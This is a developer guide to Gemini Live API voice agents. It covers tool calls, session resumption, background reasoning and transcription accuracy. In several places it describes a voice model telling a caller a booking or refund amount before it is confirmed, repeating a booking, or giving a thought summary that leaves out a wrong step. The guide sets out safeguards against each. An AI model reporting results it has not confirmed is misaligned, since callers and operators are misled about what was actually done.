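Resumption is off unless the developer requests it in the setup message. When it is on, the server regularly sends the application a handle, a code that identifies the current state of the session, and the application keeps the latest one. About 60 seconds before closing the connection, the server sends a `GoAway` message with the time remaining. The application then opens a new connection and includes the handle in its setup message, so the conversation continues with its history intact. A pause between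 turns is a good time to switch because the caller is least likely to notice.

The same method works when a phone loses its signal or moves from Wi-Fi to a mobile network. The Gemini API accepts a handle for up to 2 hours after the session ends, and the Agent Platform accepts one for up to 24 hours. A hospital could let a patient ring back after a dropped call and continue from the same point. The hospital should check who is calling before it resumes the session, because someone else in the household may be using the same phone.

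## Calling tools while the conversation continues

To book a flight or check a doctor's diary, a live model sends the application a function call. The result can take several seconds, and the caller may keep talking while it is pending. Developers therefore have to decide whether the model should wait for the result and when it should tell the caller.

### From declaration to result

Suppose a travel company wants its voice agent to book tickets. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference* describes the messages involved:

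1. The application declares a booking function in the setup message at the start of the session. The declaration gives the function's name, a description of what it does, and the details it needs, such as a flight number.
2. When the caller asks for a ticket, the model chooses the function and fills in the details. The server sends this request to the application in a `toolCall` message, with an ID for each call.
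3. The application runs its booking code, which contacts the airline.
4. The application sends the outcome back in a `toolResponse` message with the same ID.
5. The model uses the outcome in what it says next.

The IDs matter when several calls are running, because the results may come back in a different order. In its software library reference, Google tells developers to put a successful result under the key `output` and a failure under `error`. An application should always report failures, since otherwise the model can't tell the caller that the airline rejected the booking. If the model produces an invalid call, the server gives `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` as the reason the turn ended, and the application should prompt the model to try again.

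With 3.8 Live, Google Cloud also lets an application replace the list of functions during a session. For example, a bank could add its payment function only after the caller passes an identity check. Each change can slow the model because the server must reprocess the start of the prompt, so Google Cloud recommends changing the list only when necessary. According to Google's *Live API* reference from April, the Gemini API allows such changes only when the application pauses and resumes the session.

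Google runs some tools itself. Google's *Tool use with Live API* shows how to switch on Google Search in the same session as the developer's own functions, and the application doesn't have to return any search results.

### Blocking and asynchronous calls

A blocking call makes the model wait for the result before it says anything more. An asynchronous call, which Google labels `NON_BLOCKING`, runs while the model keeps listening and talking. The three recent models differ in what they allow, according to Google:

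| Model | Blocking calls | Asynchronous calls | Choice of when to mention the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | the only kind | no | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | optional | default | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | no | the only kind | no |

With 3.1 Flash Live, a ten-second flight search could mean ten seconds of silence. 3.8 Live can answer other questions during the search.

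Developers choose the type of call with a `behavior` setting in each function's declaration. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* recommends asynchronous calls for looking things up and blocking calls for payments, bookings and account changes. Blocking keeps the model from telling a caller "you're booked" before the airline has confirmed the booking. Developers who use a framework should check that it passes the setting on, because 3.8 Live treats any function without the setting as asynchronous.

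Google's documents conflict on this default. Google listed "default asynchronous function calling" among the features of 3.8 Live at its release. But in late September, the Thai edition of the tool guide, *การใช้เครื่องมือกับ Live API*, still described calls as blocking by default, even though its code samples used 3.8 Live. That statement is probably a leftover, since it also appears in the English guide from April, which covers only older models. Setting `behavior` explicitly for every function avoids the problem.

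The application also has to keep receiving messages while an asynchronous call runs. Most applications have a loop that receives messages from Google, including the model's speech. If that loop waits ten seconds for a flight search, it can't receive anything else, and the conversation freezes even though the model is still working. Google Cloud tells developers to run slow functions in a background task, but considers it safe for the loop to wait for a quick one, such as a weather lookup.

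### Google's flight-booking example

Google Cloud illustrates asynchronous calls with a caller who asks for the 2 pm flight to New York. The model sends a `book_ticket` call. The application starts the booking in the background and sends the model a text message telling it to repeat a sentence that asks the caller to wait. The caller asks what time it is in New York, and the model answers. When the booking goes through, the application returns the status "booked", and the model tells the caller to expect a confirmation text within five minutes.

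Asking the caller to wait lets them know that something is happening. It also makes them less likely to ask "are you there?", which can prompt the model to make the same booking again.

This example makes a booking with an asynchronous call, which contradicts Google Cloud's advice. The code on the same page declares a similar function, `book_flight`, as blocking and describes it as irreversible. The dialogue is probably older than the advice. The April version of Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* already contained the dialogue but didn't mention blocking calls. By mid-November, Google Cloud had added the blocking option and notes on the 3.8 models, so the rest of the current page applies to those models. The dialogue still accurately shows how an asynchronous call works, but developers should follow the newer advice for real bookings.

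Google Cloud warns that the server cancels a blocking call when new input arrives from the user. If `book_ticket` were a blocking call, the question about the time in New York would cancel it, and an impatient "hello?" during the silence might too.

The text message asking the model to reassure the caller could have the same effect, because the April Gemini API reference counts text as user activity. If the tool call is blocking, it is safer to have the system instructions tell the model to ask the caller to wait and then call the tool.

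Blocking calls should also be as short as possible, to leave less time for an interruption. The travel agent could search for flights and check the passenger's details with asynchronous calls, then use a blocking call only for the purchase. Extended Thinking doesn't offer blocking calls, so its instructions should forbid it from confirming a booking before the result arrives. As an extra safeguard, the application can send the written confirmation itself, only after the airline accepts the booking.

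### When the caller hears the result

With 3.8 Live, the application can add a `scheduling` setting to the result of an asynchronous call. The table shows how each policy affects the flight example if the caller has asked for the time in New York.

| Policy | The question about the time | News of the booking | Google Cloud's recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SILENT` | the model answers it | only if the caller asks | intermediate results |
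| `WHEN_IDLE` | the model answers it first | straight after that answer | final results |
| `INTERRUPT` | the model drops it | at once | critical alerts |

`INTERRUPT` is a poor choice for an ordinary booking, because the caller has to ask the question again. It would make sense if the agent had just learned that the caller's flight was about to leave early.

Google Cloud says the model may occasionally talk about the call even with `SILENT` set, and suggests adding an instruction to say nothing when it uses that function. You can also return no result, which suits a function that only saves a note, but then the model can't tell the caller whether the note was saved. This won't work with a blocking call, because the model would keep waiting for the result.

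If the application doesn't set a policy, 3.8 Live uses `WHEN_IDLE`. In April, Google Cloud said only that the API would handle results without a policy by its "original method", so developers moving older code to 3.8 Live should set one explicitly.

The documents also spell the third policy differently. The Google guide to the Live API's capabilities uses `INTERRUPTED`, while Google Cloud's page and the code samples in the tool guide use `INTERRUPT`. `INTERRUPT` is the safer choice because the samples use it as a named constant from Google's software library.

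The documentation is inconsistent about where `scheduling` goes. The tool guide puts it inside the `response` object, next to the function's output, while Google Cloud's documentation puts it beside that object. Google Cloud's version matches Google's library reference, which lists the scheduling policy as a separate property of the result. If a developer puts `scheduling` inside `response`, the API may treat it as part of the booking data and use the default policy.

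Extended Thinking doesn't support scheduling. Google Cloud warns that sending the setting to a preview version of the model closes the session with error 1007. Code shared between the two 3.8 models needs to omit the setting for Extended Thinking, or the call will drop as soon as the first tool result comes back.

### Several results at once

A caller who wants to compare fares may trigger searches of three airlines at once. If the application returns each result with `WHEN_IDLE`, the model makes three separate announcements. Google Cloud gives two ways to combine them. The application can send the first two results as `SILENT` and the last as `WHEN_IDLE`, or it can wait for all three and send them together.

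With the first method, the model can use a fare that arrives early if the caller asks about it, but the application has to track which searches are still running. Sending all the fares together is simpler and is the only one of the two methods that works with Extended Thinking, but one slow airline delays them all.

Even a single tool call can make the agent speak twice. In *Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call*, a thread on LiveKit's community forum, a developer using an older Gemini 2.5 model asked how to stop the agent from speaking again once a result arrived. Someone suggested in reply moving to 3.1 Flash Live, which waits for the result. Developers using 3.8 Live can make the function blocking, or return its result as `SILENT` if the caller doesn't need to hear it.

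For long tasks, Google's library also has a `willContinue` setting, which signals that more results will follow from the same call. An agent could use it to report the first fares while the search continues. It applies only to asynchronous calls and doesn't work on the Agent Platform.

### When the model books twice

Google Cloud says there is a small chance that the model will repeat a call before it receives the first result. In its example, the model answers a question about the time in New York and sends a second `book_ticket` call with the answer. Google Cloud says the application can ignore the duplicate while the first booking is still pending.

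*Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*, a report by the developer marcelo7, describes duplicate calendar events from an older model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The developer worked around this by ignoring any call with the same function name and details as one from the previous three seconds or so.

A three-second filter would probably miss the duplicate in Google Cloud's example, which arrives after the caller has asked another question and the model has answered it. Google Cloud's rule catches it, but misses a repeat that arrives after the first booking has finished. Both methods also have to recognize that two calls are duplicates, which is harder if the model writes "2 pm" in one and "14:00" in the other.

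The most reliable protection is to make booking idempotent, so that repeating a request has no further effect. The application can give each booking a key made from the phone call, the passenger and the flight, and store the outcome under that key. If the same request arrives again, the application returns the stored confirmation instead of buying another ticket. The function call's ID is unsuitable as a key because a repeated function call will probably have a new ID. Callers who want two seats should be able to ask for them in one request, so the function needs a field for the number of passengers.

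If the duplicate is a blocking call, the application should still answer it, because the model is waiting for a result. It can return the stored confirmation.

### When an interruption cancels the booking

When an interruption cancels pending function calls, the server identifies them to the application. Google Cloud says the application may then try to undo any effects the calls have had. The server can't do this itself because the effects may be outside its control, such as a ticket that an airline has already issued.

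Google's documents leave it unclear whether this also applies to asynchronous calls. The Google guide says that an interruption discards "any pending function calls", without an exception. Google Cloud says that functions run independently of the conversation's turns. In its example, the caller asks about New York after the model has finished speaking, and the booking continues. Asking a second earlier would interrupt the model and might cancel the booking. Developers should test both cases and handle cancellations whatever the results.

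The cancellation arrives in a `toolCallCancellation` message, which contains the IDs of the tool calls but not what the caller said. The application therefore can't tell from the message whether the caller interrupted to stop the booking ("wait, that's the wrong date") or still wants the ticket ("great, thanks"). If it automatically refunds a ticket the caller still wants, the model may book it again and the company may have to pay a fee.

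The application should therefore first check how far the booking has got. If it hasn't contacted the airline yet, it can stop. If the ticket already exists, the application should keep the record and tell the model about it in a text message, so that the agent can ask the caller whether to keep the ticket. An idempotent booking function also helps, because a repeated request for the same flight returns the existing ticket.

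On the Gemini API, developers can prevent callers from interrupting by choosing the `NO_INTERRUPTION` setting, according to Google's April reference. But it applies from the start of the session, so callers would have to listen to every long answer in full, which seems a large drawback when the aim is to protect a few bookings.

A lost connection can cause similar trouble. Google says the server can't issue a new resumption handle while function calls are running, and that resuming with an older one loses some data. If the connection drops during a booking, the restored conversation may not include the request, and the model could repeat it when the caller asks about the ticket. The application should store bookings outside the session and give the model the current status after reconnecting.

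### When the result is out of date

A flight search may finish after the caller has started asking about hotels. `WHEN_IDLE` prevents the model from talking over the caller, but it waits only for the current exchange to end, so the model may announce the fares between two questions about hotels. That is usually acceptable if the result identifies what it refers to. A result that contains the route, date and departure time gives the model more context than the "booked" in Google Cloud's example.

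A result can also become outdated if the caller changes the request while the tool is running, for example by asking for Friday fares and then switching to Saturday. The application should compare each result with the latest request before returning it. It can then send the Friday fares as `SILENT`, with a note that the caller has changed the date, and let the model announce only the Saturday fares. With Extended Thinking, the application could hold the Friday fares and send them together with the Saturday fares, clearly labeled.

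An outdated booking needs more care than an outdated search, because a silent result would hide a charge from the caller. If the caller changes the date after the application has bought the Friday ticket, the application should return the booking result with `WHEN_IDLE`, so that the agent can say what it has booked and offer to change it.

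## Background reasoning in Extended Thinking

Like slow tools, reasoning can cause silence on a call, because the model takes time to work through a problem by generating tokens that the caller never hears. Ten seconds of silence on the phone sounds like a dropped line, whereas people in a text chat will watch a progress indicator for that long.

Developers using Google's previous voice model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, had to choose between accuracy and speed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* gives results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions. At its highest thinking level, the model answered 95.9% correctly and took 2.98 seconds to respond. At the lowest level, it took 0.96 seconds but got only 70.5% right. Google made the lowest level the default to keep replies fast.

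### Interleaved and background reasoning

The two 3.8 models reason differently. Gemini 3.8 Live uses what Google calls interleaved reasoning, and Google promises dialogue "without reasoning delays" in the release notes. Google doesn't define interleaved reasoning in the notes, but in AI generally, it means that a model alternates short stretches of reasoning with its replies or function calls, instead of doing all the reasoning first.

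Extended Thinking uses background reasoning, so it can keep working on a hard problem while it talks. Google lets developers control the depth of this reasoning but not that of 3.8 Live:

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Gemini 3.8 Live | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it reasons | before the reply | interleaved | in the background |
| Thinking level | minimal (default), low, medium or high | none | low, medium or high |
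| Does `turnComplete` mean it has finished? | yes | yes | not while it is reasoning |

Developers moving from 3.1 Flash Live must leave this setting out of code for 3.8 Live, and can't use "minimal" in code for Extended Thinking. Google's Python sample for the setting lacks a comma after the list of response types, so it won't run as printed.

The levels are relative, and Google's guide doesn't define them in seconds or tokens. LiveKit's *Gemini Live API* warns that more thinking adds latency. The caller still has to wait for the answer, even though background reasoning removes the silence. LiveKit's hosted service defaults to "low", which seems a sensible starting point.

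The application sets the level when it opens the connection. According to Google, it can change the level later only by pausing and resuming the session, so switching from low to high when a caller asks a harder question interrupts the session.

### A billing dispute from start to finish

Suppose a customer calls a mobile phone company about a December bill of $67.50. The company bills in advance, so the customer had paid $60 for November before moving from a $60 plan to a $45 plan on 16 November, halfway through the month. An employee had also promised a $10 credit.

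The correct bill is $45 for December, plus $22.50 for half of November on the new plan, minus $30 for the unused half month on the old plan, minus the $10 credit. That comes to $27.50, so the company has charged $40 too much. With Extended Thinking, the call might go like this:

1. The caller finishes explaining, and the model says something like "let me check that". Wheatley reports that both 3.8 models can use such early cues.
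2. The model makes asynchronous function calls for the bill, the plan history and the notes from earlier calls.
3. The server reports that the model has completed its turn, but gives the session's status as `IN_PROGRESS`.
4. The model makes a progress remark, such as "I can see the plan change on the sixteenth, so I'm checking how we split the month".
5. The model finishes the calculation, tells the caller that the bill should be $27.50, and offers to refund the difference. The server now gives the status as `IDLE`.

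Google DeepMind says that Extended Thinking "narrates its progress in real time". Google's *Gemini Live API Development Skill* (2026), a set of instructions for AI coding assistants, describes the same feature more modestly, as "spoken conversational fillers". If the model narrates a step, the caller can correct a mistake, for example by pointing out that the plan changed on the sixth, whereas a filler only shows that the line is still open.

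Progress remarks can also do harm if the model announces a conclusion too early. If it says "it looks like we owe you $30" before it has read the note about the credit, it will have to correct itself a few seconds later, and the caller may stop trusting either figure. The system instructions should let the model say what it is checking but not mention an amount until it has finished.

The caller may also speak while the model is working, and Google's guide doesn't specify how an interruption affects background reasoning. If an impatient "hello?" makes the model start again, a long dispute could take much more time to resolve. Developers should test interruptions at each thinking level, both during a progress remark and in the silence after it.

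### How the application knows that the model has finished

In the Live API, the `turnComplete` message normally means that the model will generate nothing more until the application sends something. With Extended Thinking, the model can complete a spoken turn, such as "let me check that", and then speak again without new input. The server therefore always sends a status alongside `turnComplete`. The field is `interactionStatus` in the raw messages and `interaction_status` in Google's guide. `IN_PROGRESS` means the model is still working, and `IDLE` means it isn't.

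Code written for 3.8 Live can easily close an Extended Thinking session too early. Google's JavaScript samples for transcription collect messages until the first `turnComplete` and then close the session, which works with 3.8 Live, the model they use. If a developer changed only the model name, the application would hang up on the customer right after "let me check that". Before closing the session, the application needs to wait for a `turnComplete` with the status `IDLE`, and then for its own playback queue to empty.

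Silence timers need the same check. With Extended Thinking, a timer that prompts the agent after a long silence should run only when the session is idle. Otherwise the prompt may disturb the reasoning that the caller is waiting for. Tech Dev Notes recorded a similar warning from Google in September that messages sent on a blind timer can interrupt the reasoning of robots that use streaming models.

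Reconnecting is harder to schedule because the server doesn't issue a resumption handle while the model is generating. Google's reference doesn't specify whether background reasoning counts as generating. If it does, a dropped connection during a dispute could lose part of the work, and a pause after a progress remark would be a bad time to reconnect even though nobody is speaking. The application should wait for `IDLE` before reconnecting if the server's warning leaves enough time.

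### Thought summaries

Developers can ask for a summary of the model's reasoning by setting `include_thoughts` to true alongside the thinking level. In ordinary streaming requests to Gemini models, Google returns these summaries in pieces while the model is working. The summaries are meant for the developer, so an application that shows captions should keep them off the caller's screen. LiveKit's plugin leaves them out of its transcripts.

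In the billing dispute, a summary could help an employee see why the agent offered $40. It might show that the model counted 15 days on each plan, or that it missed the credit. But the summary is the model's own account, and it can leave out the step that went wrong. The company should recalculate the refund in ordinary code before paying it.

The server can also report how many tokens the model used for thinking, which Google bills for. Developers can compare this number for the same test calls at "low" and "high" to get a rough idea of what those settings mean for their application.

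According to Tech Dev Notes, Google's general guide to thinking says that `max_output_tokens` is a hard cutoff on reasoning and visible output combined. The Live API accepts a limit with the same name. If it works the same way there and a developer sets it low to keep spoken answers short, the model could use most of it on reasoning and stop mid-sentence. Asking for short answers in the system instructions is safer.

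### How a model can reason and talk at the same time

Google's release notes and developer guides describe what an application sends and receives, but not how background reasoning works inside the model. They don't explain whether one network both talks and reasons or a second one reasons behind it, or how the system decides when to make a progress remark. On release day, Google published a guide, *Thinking in the Live API*. Tech Dev Notes lists its subjects as background reasoning, fillers, the status signal and the choice between the two models, which also concern how to use the models.

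Academic work shows two ways to reason in the background. *STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on a model's ability to generate speech faster than a person can listen to it. The model generates a short piece of speech, then uses the spare time while the user hears it to generate a piece of silent reasoning before the next piece of speech. The researchers found that a model using this method started speaking as soon as models that didn't reason, and beat them by 15% on math questions.

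The same group's *SHANKS* (2025) starts reasoning earlier, while the user is still talking. It cuts the incoming speech into fixed-length pieces and reasons after each one, using all the speech so far. In a test with software tools, it completed 56.9% of its tool calls before the user finished speaking. In the billing dispute, a model like this could fetch the bill while the customer was still describing the plan change. But people correct themselves, as the truck operator in the freight study did, so a model that acts on the first half of a sentence may have to undo its work.

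STITCH's alternation resembles what Google calls interleaved reasoning, and its silent work during playback resembles background reasoning. But Google hasn't said it uses either method, and a fast model that speaks, backed by a larger one, could sound much the same to a caller.

### Choosing between the two models

Google recommends 3.8 Live as the default for most voice agents and Extended Thinking "when higher background reasoning is required". Google DeepMind adds that 3.8 Live suits high call volumes at low cost, while Extended Thinking is best for complex, multi-step problems. Neither description gives a clear threshold for choosing between the models, so it helps to apply the guidance to two calls.

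In the first, a customer asks where an order is. The agent takes the order number, looks it up and reads out the delivery date. This takes almost no reasoning, and most of the wait comes from the company's database. 3.8 Live is clearly the better choice here, because Extended Thinking would add little except perhaps a few fillers and would prevent the developer from scheduling when the caller hears the result.

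The billing dispute fits Google's description of Extended Thinking because the agent has to combine three records, apply a rule about part-months and identify a missing credit. But if the company writes a function that calculates the correct bill from the account history, 3.8 Live only has to call it and explain the result. This approach is also easier to check because the function gives the same answer every time. Extended Thinking is more useful for disputes that the developers didn't foresee, where no such function exists.

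Extended Thinking is better suited to working out a complicated refund, but it lacks the blocking calls that Google Cloud recommends for payments. If the company uses it, the agent could propose the refund and the company's own software or an employee could approve it.

Most phone lines get both kinds of call, and an application can't change models within a session, even when it resumes one. It could start every call on 3.8 Live and open a new session with Extended Thinking for a dispute, passing on a summary of the conversation. It could also stay on 3.8 Live and send the dispute to a text model through an asynchronous function call. This avoids a mid-call handover, but the developer has to write the progress remarks or prompt for them.

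The choice of model sometimes depends on where the application has to run. Extended Thinking isn't listed for the Agent Platform, and LiveKit's hosted service has a dedicated European endpoint only for 3.8 Live.

Where both are available, developers should run the same recorded disputes through 3.8 Live and each level of Extended Thinking, counting the wrong amounts and timing the wait until the final answer. Timing only the first sound would make Extended Thinking seem faster than it is, because "let me check that" comes quickly however long the reasoning takes. The recordings can be reused to compare the reasoning settings of Gemini 4 Live.

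## Transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe has two versions. The live version lets an application act on the text while the caller is still on the line. The version for recordings uses the Interactions API, Google's interface for single requests, and returns the whole transcript in one response. The table is based on Google's guide to live transcription and Google's *Audio transcription*, and applies to the Gemini API.

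| | Live audio | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Result | text that the model revises as the caller speaks | one complete transcript |
| Longest audio | 10 minutes per session | 1 hour, or 30 minutes with speaker labels or word timestamps |
| Language detection | yes | yes |
| Custom vocabulary | up to 1,000 terms | up to 1,000 terms |
| Smart mode | yes | yes |
| Speaker labels | no | up to 8 speakers |
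| Timestamps | for each utterance | for each word |

A hospital needs the live version if it wants to know what a patient is asking for while the call is still going on. If it also wants a record of who said what, it has to save the audio and send the file for transcription afterwards.

### Live transcription

The application streams audio as it would to a live agent, with the same options for detecting the end of a turn, but requests text instead of speech. While the caller talks, the model returns quick interim transcripts and keeps revising them. When the caller pauses or finishes the turn, it returns a final transcript, which it doesn't change. An app that shows captions should overwrite the interim text with each update and add only final text to the record, or the same words will appear repeatedly on the screen.

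Waiting for the final transcript may improve accuracy less than developers expect. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested streaming models from several companies in June, before Google released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. On average, the final transcript had only about 0.7 fewer errors per 100 words than the first text to arrive after the speaker stopped, and for most models the two were equally accurate. An agent could reasonably start looking up a patient's record from interim text, but it should wait for the final transcript before it books or cancels anything, because a few models improved a lot between the two.

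A live transcription session can last up to 10 minutes. Google's guide doesn't mention a way to extend it, so an application that handles longer calls should open a new session before the limit, preferably during a pause. Transcription depends much less on earlier turns than a conversation does, so switching should affect the transcript little as long as no one is mid-word. The new session needs the same settings as the old one, including any custom vocabulary.

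### Languages and custom vocabulary

Google advertises more than 85 languages, but that total includes regional variants. The Agent Platform list has 86 entries for 77 languages, because some languages have several entries, such as English with four and Spanish with three. Google Cloud marks 23 of the languages as supported in at least one variant and the other 54, including Arabic, Hebrew and Thai, as experimental.

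The model detects the language automatically and can follow a speaker who switches languages mid-sentence. Developers who know which languages to expect can supply language codes, which Google says improves accuracy. The setting accepts more than one code, so a clinic with English-speaking and Spanish-speaking patients can specify both languages. Google's Gemini API samples use the code for Spanish as spoken in Spain, but the accompanying list of supported languages includes only the Latin American and US variants. Google Cloud's list includes all three.

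Custom vocabulary makes the model more likely to recognize particular words, such as the names of a hospital's doctors or drugs. Both versions accept up to 1,000 terms but usually work best with 100 or fewer. Google advises leaving out everyday words, and Google Cloud adds that the model follows the list more reliably when the developer also sets the language.

A hospital with several hundred doctors and a long list of drugs has more names than the limit of 100 useful terms allows, but developers can tailor the list to each call. If the caller has already picked cardiology from a menu, for example, the application can send only the cardiologists' names and common heart drugs.

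### Verbatim and smart mode

By default, the model transcribes in verbatim mode, which keeps filler words, repetitions and false starts. Smart mode removes these, resolves corrections, and formats lists, dates and amounts. The difference shows in the main part of one of Google's examples:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Speech | "I think we should, uh, invite Alice and, wait no, Bob and Carol." |
| Verbatim mode | "I think we should uh invite Alice and wait no Bob and Carol." |
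| Smart mode | "I think we should invite Bob and Carol." |

Smart mode's transcript probably reflects what the speaker meant, but a reader can't tell from it that the speaker mentioned Alice. That is fine for a dictated message or a to-do list, but not for a record that has to be exact, such as a patient's consent, a complaint or a witness statement. If a patient says "I took two, no, three of the tablets", a doctor investigating an overdose needs to know that the patient hesitated.

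Verbatim mode is also safer for a voice agent that passes the transcript to a text model. The truck operator in the freight study corrected a price from 18,000 to 18,500. If smart mode resolves such a correction wrongly, the text model receives only the wrong figure, with no sign of the correction. Verbatim mode keeps both figures, so the text model can work out which one is meant or ask the caller. Smart mode could still help with older software that expects a single value, such as a form field for an account code.

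Smart mode may also make live captions jump. Google says the final transcript contains the cleaned-up wording, so "Alice" could appear in the interim text and then disappear.

Even verbatim mode may not preserve a speaker's exact words, because Google lists number formatting among the model's general features. In its example, "twenty six million dollars" becomes "$26M". If you may have to prove exactly what someone said, it's worth keeping the recording, which also lets you transcribe the call in the other mode later.

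### Who spoke, and when

The version for recordings can distinguish speakers (diarization) by attaching a label such as `spk_1` or `spk_2` to each word. The labels don't identify people, so the hospital's software still has to work out which speaker is the doctor. A call center that records each side of a phone call as a separate file can avoid this problem by transcribing the two files separately.

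Word timestamps give the start and end of each word to a fraction of a second. They let a supervisor click on a sentence and hear that moment in the call, or an editor line up subtitles with a video. According to Google's model page, they also reduce transcript accuracy, though the page doesn't give a figure. They are worth turning on only if the application uses them.

A request can combine speaker labels with word timestamps, and Google's sample code adds a custom vocabulary to both. Smart mode doesn't work with speaker labels or word timestamps. To get tidy meeting minutes that name each speaker, a company therefore has to request a verbatim transcript with speaker labels and have a text model clean it up. Google DeepMind's *AI transcription* suggests speaker labels for compliance audits, which aren't affected by this restriction because they need verbatim text.

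A transcript's speaker labels can be much less stable than its words. swyxbench's *AI Engineer transcription, timing, and diarization*, a study of technical conference talks, ran ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 twice on 1,041 recordings with different settings. The two runs disagreed on about 1% of the words but found a different number of speakers in 409 of the recordings. These results are for another company's model, and the change in settings may explain part of the difference. Still, a company that plans to discipline an employee over something in a transcript should listen to the recording first.

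Google gives conflicting figures for the number of speakers and the file length the model can handle. The launch post lists speaker labels "for up to three speakers" but calls support for "3+ speakers" experimental. The developer guides give a limit of eight and also describe three or more as experimental. The figures are compatible if the model handles two speakers reliably and tries to separate up to eight. That would suit a phone call or a consultation, but a meeting of five people needs testing.

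The Gemini API accepts files up to an hour long, or up to 30 minutes with speaker labels or timestamps. Google Cloud's table gives a maximum of 15 minutes on the Agent Platform, but according to the note beside it, that limit applies only when such features are on. It's safest to assume a 15-minute limit for every file there.

Developers have to split long recordings because of these limits. A 45-minute consultation with speaker labels needs two requests on the Gemini API and three on the Agent Platform. The labels may not match from one part to the next, so `spk_1` could be the doctor in the first part and the patient in the second. If the parts overlap by a minute, the software can match the labels by comparing how each part labels the shared speech.

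### How testers measure accuracy

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate (WER), which compares it with a reference transcript that a person has checked:

WER = (substituted words + inserted words + deleted words) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose a patient calls a hospital and says "I want to move my appointment to Thursday", and the model transcribes this as "I want to move appointment over to Tuesday". It has deleted "my", inserted "over" and substituted "Tuesday" for "Thursday". That is three errors against the eight words spoken, or a WER of 37.5%. WER counts the three errors equally, although the first two are harmless and the third sends the patient to the hospital on the wrong day.

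Google reports an average WER of 4.0% for the live version and 2.6% for recordings, or about one error in 25 words and one in 38. Both figures come from Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm uses about eight hours of English audio from three sources:

| Source | Amount | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Speech typical of requests to voice agents | 469 clips, about 250 minutes | 50% |
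| European Parliament speeches | 628 clips, about 119 minutes | 25% |
| Company earnings calls | 6 calls, about 115 minutes | 25% |

The firm keeps the first set private, which makes it harder for companies to train their models on the answers. Before scoring, the firm removes differences that don't affect meaning, such as "25" for "twenty-five", and deletes fillers such as "um". The results therefore don't measure how faithfully verbatim mode preserves hesitation, and they aren't a test of smart mode.

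The gap between 4.0% and 2.6% may overstate how much less accurate the live version is. Artificial Analysis normally tests models that transcribe recordings on whole earnings calls, but for most streaming models it splits the calls into pieces of about 30 seconds. These short pieces provide less context for identifying a company's name or an unusual term.

### Rivals and speed

Google called Gemini 3.5 Transcribe its "most precise speech-to-text model yet", which leaves room for other companies to do better. By 24 November, 12 models had a lower error rate on recordings in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. This is a selection:

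| Model | Company | WER | Seconds of audio transcribed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% | 20.0 |
| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% | 55.9 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% | 341.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6% | 102.5 |
| GPT Transcribe | OpenAI | 3.3% | 63.6 |
| Chirp 3 | Google | 4.3% | 30.7 |

Google's model makes nine more errors per 1,000 words than the leader. That would hardly matter in many applications, and Google's model is five times as fast as Alibaba's. However, Microsoft's model is both more accurate and faster than Google's.

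For live audio, the lowest error rates in the June test were 3.59% for Cartesia's Ink-2 and 3.64% for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime. Their final transcripts arrived 0.21 and 0.14 seconds after speech ended, respectively. Google's 4.0% would have put it close behind them on accuracy, but rivals have had six months to improve since then.

Google also says the time to a final transcript "improves by 70%" over Chirp 3, its previous transcription model, as measured by Artificial Analysis. That presumably means a one-second wait would shrink to 0.3 seconds. In its announcement, Google promises a delay of less than a second but doesn't give exact times.

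Callers may notice little of this gain. Artificial Analysis starts its timer only after a separate detector detects the end of speech, so the result excludes the silence needed for that detection. A faster recognizer would hardly have helped in the freight calls, where recognition rarely delayed the reply. The gain matters more in applications that end turns early, for example when the user releases a push-to-talk button.

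### What an average hides

In *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, Superwhisper (2026), which makes a dictation app, tested the model on eight sets of English recordings. The average WER was 8.2%, about three times the figure Google quotes for recordings. The results ranged from 4.0% on LibriSpeech, in which people read books aloud, to 15.8% on one set of earnings calls, with 10.7% on meetings. On Common Voice, a collection of short clips, the WER was 4.6% for Australian speakers and 9.1% on a separate set of spontaneous speech.

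Some of these errors may come from mistakes in the reference transcripts. Artificial Analysis corrected the references for the earnings calls in its own test. It also stopped using recordings from AMI, the collection used for Superwhisper's meeting score, because the transcripts weren't good enough. Even so, the error rate is likely to be above 2.6% when people interrupt each other in a noisy room. In the June test, the lowest error rate for any streaming model was 2.0% on parliamentary speeches and 5.3% on earnings calls.

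Superwhisper's highest error rate was 15.8%, on earnings calls for which it also supplied a vocabulary list, compared with 8.8% on another set of earnings calls without a list. The recordings may have been different, so this doesn't prove that the list caused harm. But the model's recall was 86.7%, so it apparently missed about one listed term in eight. A custom vocabulary makes the model more likely to transcribe a name correctly, but doesn't guarantee it.

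A transcript that is accurate overall can still get many names wrong. On one talk in swyxbench, NVIDIA's Parakeet v3 differed from the reference on fewer than 4% of the words, but it wrote "Cloud" in 19 of the 26 places where the reference had "Claude". Another model produced the reference, so these figures are approximate. Syllable's *The Best speech-to-text (STT) models (STT Benchmarks)* tested older models on 97 short clips. Those models also had difficulty with names such as "Mai Pham", but they handled phone numbers and dates well, apart from occasional trouble with repeated digits.

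Google says the model accurately captures postal codes and order IDs, but it hasn't published a separate error rate for them. That rate matters because one wrong character makes the whole code wrong. If the live version got each digit wrong 4% of the time, independently, it would transcribe a ten-digit phone number correctly only about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Digits are probably easier to transcribe than the average word, so the actual accuracy should be higher, but an agent should still read important numbers back to the caller.

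Accents outside the test sets are another gap. For other languages, Google reports a WER of 5.50% live and 5.04% for recordings on FLEURS, a multilingual set of sentences read aloud. These are averages over "a set of top languages and locales", so they are little help in predicting accuracy for a Swahili speaker or a caller with a strong regional accent.
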